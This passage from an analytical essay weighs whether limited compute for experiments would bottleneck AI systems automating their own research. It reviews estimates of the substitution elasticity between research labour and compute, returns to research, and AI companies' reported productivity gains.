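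These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7, but they don't provide a better one. Other studies estimate how far research effort can replace compute in AI itself.

### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson's main reply is that AI researchers would find ways to learn more from a fixed stock of chips. They could choose more promising experiments, check the code for errors before running it and study every result closely. Some projects have a lot of room for such improvements. In Li's study of dashcam videos, for example, unnoticed errors affected most of the experiments.

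Companies could also stop unpromising runs early. If one stopped 90 of every 100 runs after a tenth of their length, it could do about five times as many experiments with the same compute. But the ranking of runs can change late in training, so some of the stopped runs would have been the best ones.

A third option is to run experiments on smaller models. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Whether results on small models hold for large ones depends a good deal on the difference in size and the kind of change being tested.

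All three methods could speed up research, but each may give only a one-time gain. If a company learns to use experiments a tenth as large, it can run ten times as many, but the experiments would have to keep getting smaller for progress to keep accelerating. Whitfill and Wu likewise argue that a fixed ability to extrapolate from smaller experiments doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion.

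More efficient algorithms could keep increasing the number of experiments an AI can run. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. An AI that improves its software therefore gets more researchers and more experiments at the same time. Davidson thinks this undermines the original argument, which assumed that one input stays fixed.

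He adds that some kinds of progress need few large experiments. Better prompts, short rounds of further training, and programs that let a model use tools can all make it more capable. If any one of these improved models enough, a bottleneck on other kinds of progress wouldn't matter.

### Davidson's estimate of the maximum speed

Davidson finds it implausible that the maximum speed of progress is below 10 times today's, and he doubts that it is below 30 times. He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that in this range compute wouldn't slow an intelligence explosion much in its early stages. By his own formula, though, compute would slow progress noticeably fairly soon. With 1,000 times the research effort, progress would be 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0.

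These are judgments rather than measurements, based on his reasoning about what abundant AI labour could do and on conversations with AI researchers. He also cites a survey of eight researchers, whose median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one.

Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute, which is compute multiplied by software efficiency, will grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more chips. At the older estimate that software efficiency grows threefold a year, a 100,000-fold gain would take ten and a half years. At Anson Ho's estimate of tenfold a year, it would take five. A sixfold limit on how much software progress can speed up would rule out Davidson's scenario at the older rate but not at Ho's, unless discoveries got much harder along the way.

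The cost of experiments might limit AI that improves itself, because past progress came while compute was growing. Researchers could look for easy improvements at each new scale, including algorithms that only work at that scale. With a fixed supply of chips, no new scales would open up, and the easy improvements could run out sooner. Forethought accepts this objection. It guesses that each doubling of all the research ever done currently doubles the quality of AI software one to four times. With fixed chips, it lowers that range to between 0.5 and 2 doublings, and progress accelerates only if the number is above 1.

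### The time it takes to train a successor

Each new system also has to be trained before it can design the next one, and training takes months for the largest models. If each system can design only a slightly better one, a large improvement would take many of these training runs, one after another.

A company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. In Forethought's example, a two-month run becomes 30 times as efficient, so the company could cut it to 20 days and still use ten times as much effective compute as before. If every run were shorter than the last, training time would delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. But the company would have to give up some capability in each generation, and improvements would have to come fast enough to make that worthwhile.

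### Counting near-frontier experiments

Davidson's point about efficient algorithms has an important weakness. They let a company run more experiments on models of today's ability, but its next model will be more capable than those. The experiments that matter may be near-frontier ones, which use a fixed, sizeable share of the compute in the company's largest training run. If that share is 1%, then:

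near-frontier experiments = 100 × total compute ÷ compute of a frontier run

By a rough estimate, OpenAI's 2024 budget for R&D compute would have covered at least 1,000 experiments, each 1% the size of its largest final training run. The company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year, of which about $500 million went on the final runs of all the models it released, according to Denain and Wu. The largest run can't have cost more than all of them together, so an experiment 1% its size would have cost at most $5 million. By the same method, MiniMax could have run at least 440 such experiments and Z.ai at least 810, though their frontier models were far smaller.

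The estimate for OpenAI depends heavily on what GPT-4.5 cost. Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the price per hour put that cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. The lower cost would mean 3,900 experiments and the higher one 420. The real number was lower whichever cost is right, because the $5 billion also paid for the final runs, synthetic data and unreleased models.

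Still, 1,000 is a lot of experiments of this size. One percent of the frontier run assumed in the earlier cost table is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. If OpenAI had run its 1,000 experiments one at a time on all its chips, each would have taken about nine hours. A run that small couldn't use so many chips efficiently, but OpenAI could still have done many rounds of experiments in a year, each building on the last.

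Davidson replies that AI researchers may not need near-frontier experiments. He also argues that the world can run far fewer of them than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of compute. If these experiments limited progress, algorithmic progress should have slowed over that time, and he sees no sign that it did.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the number may have fallen worldwide without falling much at any one company. A company that raises its spending from $1 million to $100 million per model can still pay $50 million for 500 experiments, each 0.1% the size of the final run. Companies rarely publish such details, so outsiders can't check.

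Counting experiments instead of raw compute also removes an objection to the bottleneck argument. Compute has grown much faster than the number of researchers since 2012. If the two were strong complements, companies should by now have more compute than their researchers can use and be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on it, but they keep buying more. If companies need near-frontier experiments, they have a reason to do so, because as their models grow they must buy more compute every year to run the same number of experiments.

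A thought experiment suggests, however, that compute can partly replace thinking. Suppose OpenAI had the same chips, but its researchers thought ten times as slowly. They could still run an automated architecture search, which would use the chips to do some of the work they were too slow to do themselves. If thinking and experiments were strong complements, extra chips would be nearly useless to them. A software intelligence explosion needs thinking to replace compute, and the example is weaker evidence for that.

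### Freezing the frontier

Better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, as Whitfill and Wu note. If A is the efficiency of the software, it multiplies both the compute available for experiments and the compute in the frontier run, so it cancels:

100 × (A × research compute) ÷ (A × frontier compute)

A company could avoid this by not making its frontier model any more capable for a while. Whitfill suggests this, though he says he needs to think about it more. Suppose the company starts with enough compute for 1,000 near-frontier experiments and keeps aiming for today's level of ability. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same model takes half as much compute to train, and so does an experiment 1% as large. The company can then run 2,000 experiments, and after ten doublings of efficiency it can run about a million.

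Whitfill and Wu's model of research shows how much difference this makes:

growth of A = θ × A^φ × F(experiments, research effort)^λ

F combines the two inputs, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether improvements get easier or harder to find as the software gets better, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. When the number of experiments is fixed and the inputs are complements, F has a ceiling, so growth keeps accelerating only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

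If the frontier is frozen, the numbers of experiments and AI researchers both increase as A rises. If they grow at the same rate, F doubles whenever A does, and growth accelerates if φ + λ is above 1. This condition is much easier to meet, and it doesn't depend on whether the inputs are complements.

The assumption that both grow at the same rate is weak. AI systems that do research need models that run efficiently, while architecture experiments mostly need efficient training, and improving one may not improve the other. Puzzle roughly doubled the speed at which a finished 70-billion-parameter model runs but didn't reduce the compute needed to train a new one. If training efficiency improved more slowly than running efficiency, experiments would become the bottleneck again.

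The company would also face a problem when it built a more capable model. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, each experiment would use only a hundred-thousandth of the compute of today's frontier run. If the company then trained a new model with as much compute as today's frontier run, it would have to rely on experiments 100,000 times smaller than that run, rather than 100 times smaller as before. It could run some larger tests first, but the same chips would again have room for only about 1,000 experiments at 1% of the new model's compute.

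OpenAI came close to keeping the size of its frontier training runs fixed in 2025. According to Epoch AI, it probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, while its spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. If GPT-5's final run cost no more than $500 million, the projected budget could have covered at least 1,800 experiments, each 1% the size of that run. But OpenAI was still trying to make its models more capable by concentrating on post-training, and Epoch AI expected it to return to larger runs with GPT-6.

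### Three separate claims

It takes different evidence to show that each training run is very expensive, that a search needs thousands of runs, and that AI therefore can't improve itself quickly. People sometimes combine these three claims when they argue that the price of training limits self-improvement.

| Claim | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Nobody can afford a blind search among frontier-size models | Frontier runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the search needs hundreds or thousands of them |
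| AI can't improve AI architectures | AI systems can't find better designs even with small experiments or by editing trained models |
| AI progress can't accelerate without more chips | Extra research effort can't make up for the lack of experiments, and better software doesn't make experiments cheap fast enough |

A blind search of 1,773 frontier-size runs would cost $1.7 trillion, which is unaffordable. That doesn't rule out AI improving architectures, because a search can be guided and can use smaller models. For about $40,000, ASI-Arch's agents found designs slightly better than their starting point, at least in small models. Nobody has shown publicly that such gains hold at frontier size, but the high cost of frontier runs alone doesn't prove that they can't.

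Even if AI never found a better architecture, progress could still accelerate through better data, training methods or code. Architecture probably accounts for a fairly small part of recent efficiency gains. Only a much broader failure, in which AI couldn't improve any kind of AI software, would by itself rule out a software intelligence explosion.

AI systems could design better architectures every year without causing an intelligence explosion, if each improvement took as long to find as the one before. A compute bottleneck would still allow a great deal of useful automated research, but it would prevent that research from speeding itself up.

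### A successor below the frontier

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), gives at least a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He expects a model to train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, starting with models below the frontier. He writes that frontier models may be harder because they cost a lot more and depend on the hard work of many people.

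Clark thinks most AI research is methodical engineering rather than brilliant ideas. Researchers enlarge a system that works, see what breaks and fix it, or they run variations of earlier experiments. He describes neural architecture search as an early way of automating the choice of what to vary. He argues that even fairly uncreative AI could therefore advance the field, though more slowly than AI with original ideas.

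Much of his evidence comes from tasks where experiments cost little. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model on an ordinary processor. The average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another test, agents fine-tune open models with up to 4 billion parameters. The best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the developers' own versions of those models. An agent can make many attempts at tasks like these, but it couldn't do that with a frontier training run.

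The cost of experiments fits the order that Clark expects. At the prices used earlier, an AI system could train a 7-billion-parameter successor for $11,000 and repeat the process 1,000 times for $11 million, whereas a single frontier run costs around $0.9 billion. But if a frontier model trained a much smaller successor, the successor would probably be worse at research. Self-improvement could compound only once the successor was the better researcher, and each attempt to train one at the frontier would cost far more.

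## Estimates of how far research effort can replace compute

Epoch AI calculated its sixfold limit on software progress using an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, a figure from American factories. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research, using data on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 when they measured compute directly and −0.10 when they counted near-frontier experiments. The first figure implies that extra research effort can easily make up for a lack of compute, while the second implies that it can't do so at all.

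### What the elasticity decides

Whitfill and Wu combine compute and research effort into a single input, F, with Epoch AI's formula, but they let compute have any weight γ instead of one half. If AI can fully replace human researchers while compute stays fixed, the condition for explosive growth depends on the elasticity, σ, φ (whether improvements get easier or harder to find), and λ (how much parallel work is wasted).

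| Elasticity | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

With compute fixed, F has a ceiling only if the elasticity of substitution is below 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, F grows at 1 − γ times the rate of research effort, where 1 − γ is the weight on effort. If it is above 1, F eventually grows as fast as the number of AI researchers.

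The next table shows what happens to F if research effort grows 100-fold while compute stays the same, giving the two inputs equal weight.

| Elasticity | F with 100 times the effort | Highest possible F |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times today's | no limit |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.89 | 7 | 325 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

With an elasticity of 0.89, progress would eventually hit a ceiling, but for a long time it would look much as it would with an elasticity of 1. In forecasting the next few years, the difference between 0.5 and 0.89 may matter more than whether the elasticity is just above or just below 1.

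### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu assume that each company buys the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, the company should then buy more compute per employee, and the size of its response reveals the elasticity:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

With an elasticity of 2, for example, a 10% rise in relative wages would lead to about 20% more compute per employee.

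They fitted this line to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. (The years they list for each company add up to only 25.) Staff numbers came from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages came from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They used the rental price of the chips each company was probably using as the price of compute.

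Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies increased their compute per employee by even more than relative prices changed. The slope of the line was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

The other version measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run. The largest training runs grew so quickly that these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests they couldn't replace experiments with more staff. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is indistinguishable from zero.

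When Whitfill and Wu allowed for errors in the underlying data, the standard error rose to 0.42. The 95% confidence interval would then extend up to about 0.7, so even this version doesn't rule out the figure from factories. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the data cover only four companies.

They also repeated both estimates in several ways:

| Version | Compute measured directly | Near-frontier experiments |
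|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Wages predicted from local pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but that's too generous for compute measured directly. A different way of calculating compute prices moved the elasticity from well above 1 to slightly below it. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so that elasticity could also be below 1.

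They give one reason to doubt the version that measures compute directly. If that version were right, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the slope, but the slope fell from 2.58 to −0.10. However, relative wages and training runs rose over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate with so few observations.

Whitfill and Wu treat all staff as alike, so their data, like the factory studies, can't show what smarter or faster researchers would achieve.

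### The one-third assumption

Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year. They took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI's other R&D compute in 2024 cost about nine times as much as its final training runs. The apparent conflict with the press figure for training probably comes from different definitions. Epoch AI counts only the run that produced a released model as final training and excludes the "derisking runs" that prepared for it, while the press figure probably included many of them.

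Getting the ratio wrong can distort the estimates only if the true ratio changes over time. If it stays fixed, the constant in the equation absorbs the error, and Whitfill and Wu give each company its own constant to allow for lasting differences between companies. OpenAI's ratio probably rose in 2025, when its spending on R&D compute grew but, by Epoch AI's estimate, its main training run shrank. Whitfill and Wu's data end before then, but similar changes may have happened earlier.

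The assumption of a constant one-third ratio weakens the estimate for near-frontier experiments the most. The number of these experiments a company could run depends on that ratio, so holding it constant implies the same number for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason.

The equation shows how serious the problem is. Under the assumption, its left-hand side becomes:

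ln(training compute) − ln(staff) − ln(3)

This version also includes training compute on the right-hand side, which absorbs the training compute on the left. The estimate of −0.10 therefore comes entirely from how staff numbers moved with relative wages. This data can't be used to test whether people can replace experiments, because the number of experiments never varies in it.

The estimate near zero is therefore weak evidence for a compute bottleneck, even though it barely changes between most versions of the analysis.

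### Returns to research

Other researchers estimate the return to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. As in Forethought's forecast, progress can keep accelerating only if this number is above 1.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a single estimate isn't enough. The standard model treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong one, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

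Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, instead divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

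The return for efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research staff:

efficiency return = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

These logarithmic rates are equivalent to efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year and staff 2.4-fold. The efficiency figure combines four estimates. The most relevant one is based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test.

For capability, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.93 a year. The calculation is:

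capability return = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The 0.46 is the share of the growth in time horizons that comes from better software rather than more compute. The 1.31 measures how quickly longer tasks become rarer. At that rate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The 0.61 is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, taken from an economic model by Epoch AI. Tadepalli gives the unrounded result as 3.45.

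The returns for capability and efficiency are both above 1, but the return for efficiency is only slightly above. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. In another 37%, only the return for capability did. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency grew. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

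Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model also includes only the compute used to run AI researchers, not the compute needed for experiments, so it can't show whether those researchers would run out of compute for experiments.

### What a compute bottleneck does to the returns

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have roughly estimated how much the need for experiments could matter. Tadepalli lists their estimates of the return to research as 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. They also estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research budgets on compute and one third on people.

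If the elasticity is exactly 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition can be rearranged as:

(1 − γ) × return to research > 1

With two thirds of the weight on compute, 1 − γ is one third, so every return has to be divided by three.

| Estimate | Return | After dividing by three |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 0.63 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency | 1.07 | 0.36 |

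All three end up well below 1, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating. The top of Ho and Whitfill's range for language models, 3.21, would still be slightly above 1 after the division.

This calculation assumes an elasticity of 1, which Ho and Whitfill chose as a simple middle case. With a higher elasticity, the penalty would eventually disappear, and with a lower one it would be larger. The penalty would also disappear if a company stopped advancing its frontier and the cost of experiments fell as fast as the cost of AI researchers.

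### How strong the feedback is today

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid needing to know the elasticity by asking how much more productive research becomes when AI gets slightly better, whatever the reason. The nine economists include Whitfill and Wu, whose earlier estimates the paper describes as inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Progress can sustain its own acceleration if:

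return to research × research gain per point × 6.5 > 1

The index rises 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7, so one extra point requires software that is roughly 17% more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because they assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. Under that assumption, each point has to make research about 15% more productive.

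To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Surveyed Anthropic engineers reported being four times as productive with Claude. If the earlier model gave no benefit at all, this works out at:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

That is a gain of 9% per point, less than the 15% required. A gain of 15% per point would have made research about nine times as productive over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the real gain was twofold, that is only about 4% per point.

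They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seems to be getting stronger. The conclusion is sensitive to their assumptions. Ho thinks efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold. With his figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the requirement would fall to about 8% per point, slightly less than the estimated 9%.

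Another calculation in the paper suggests that the requirement is harder to meet. Older estimates imply that one more point of capability has about the same effect as running 16% to 35% more AI researchers. But extra AI researchers raise total research output only in proportion to their share of the research budget. To reach the 15% requirement, AI labour would have to make up at least half of all R&D spending, and nobody outside the companies knows the current share.

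In a research note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why acceleration might be temporary

Cunningham and colleagues also explain how progress could speed up for a while and then stall. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes little compute, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less with architectures, which take a lot of compute to test.

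Suppose two processes each account for half the compute needed to train a model. If AI cuts the compute for one to almost nothing but can't improve the other, total efficiency at most doubles. Rapid progress on code could therefore leave slow architecture experiments as the main obstacle.

A shortage of compute for the final training run could have a similar effect. In an extreme example in their appendix, better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the amount of training compute:

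capability = smaller of (A, T) × T

In this example, A is the quality of a company's algorithms and T is its training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 1 to 100 increases capability from 100 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until the company gets more compute. The real relationship is probably less strict. The example builds on Gundlach and colleagues' finding that some of the largest algorithmic gains grow with scale.

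### What the companies report

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much their own systems contribute to research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a change from people writing all the code to agents that can write and edit entire files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reports that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

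If AI makes coding eight times as fast, research speeds up by less than that, because coding is only part of the work. A project that spends half its time on coding would go only about 1.8 times as fast. The other half might be spent waiting for experiments to finish, which faster coding can't shorten.

Anthropic also compared human researchers with Claude on decisions about AI research, which is more directly relevant to how much compute experiments use. Models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. If better decisions lead to fewer wasted experiments, AI could partly replace compute, but the win rate doesn't measure how much compute a good decision saves.

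OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Because the share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it may still be small. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably interpret the increase as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to OpenAI's research.

Anthropic has also sorted its research and development work into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one. Tadepalli couldn't use the results to estimate capability because Anthropic published only overall shares, without the list of tasks or their individual ratings.

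The companies produced all these figures themselves, and they have a commercial interest in appearing to make fast progress. Outside evidence is mixed. In a METR survey, technical workers thought that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, but an earlier METR experiment with experienced programmers found that AI lowered their productivity. That experiment used models from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

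### Experiments that would help

Ho and Whitfill argue that better statistics on past progress won't settle the debate and that researchers should run experiments instead. Counts of published papers leave out ideas borrowed from other fields, and company data leave out the work of academics. The standard model implies that enough researchers could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes, when in practice they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

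One proposal from Cunningham and colleagues is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, vary the amount of research labour too, and measure how much they achieve. They concede that this would be expensive and suggest using AI agents in place of people, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling the research staff, however, would reveal little about the elasticity. With equal weights, doubling research effort alone raises output 1.47 times if the elasticity is 2.58 and 1.33 times if it's 0.5. Results vary so much between research teams that an experiment would need a great many teams to detect that difference. With 100 times the effort, output would rise 35 times at the higher elasticity and only twofold at the lower one. A company could test an increase that large by running 100 times as many agents,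 though it couldn't hire that many researchers.

A variant of this experiment could show whether total compute or the number of near-frontier experiments matters more. Twenty teams of agents would each get $50,000 of compute to improve an architecture. Half could train models of up to 100 million parameters, and the other half up to a billion. Each team's best design would then get a full training run at 10 billion parameters, so each experiment would use at most 0.01% of the final run's compute in the first group and 1% in the second.

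If both groups did equally well, total compute would be the better measure, and cheap experiments could replace near-frontier ones at that scale. If the group with larger models did much better, the case for a bottleneck would be stronger. At the prices used earlier, the test would cost about $1.5 million. It would still leave a large gap between 10 billion parameters and the frontier, where, as Ho and Whitfill point out, only a few companies can afford experiments.

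Those companies could also help by publishing data they already have. Yearly figures for the compute they used in experiments and final runs would replace Whitfill and Wu's one-third assumption. Figures for the training compute of recent models would improve estimates of efficiency growth, and Tadepalli calculates that knowing the growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for data on how much companies spend running AI for research. They need this to estimate how much AI adds to research, and they found no public data on it.
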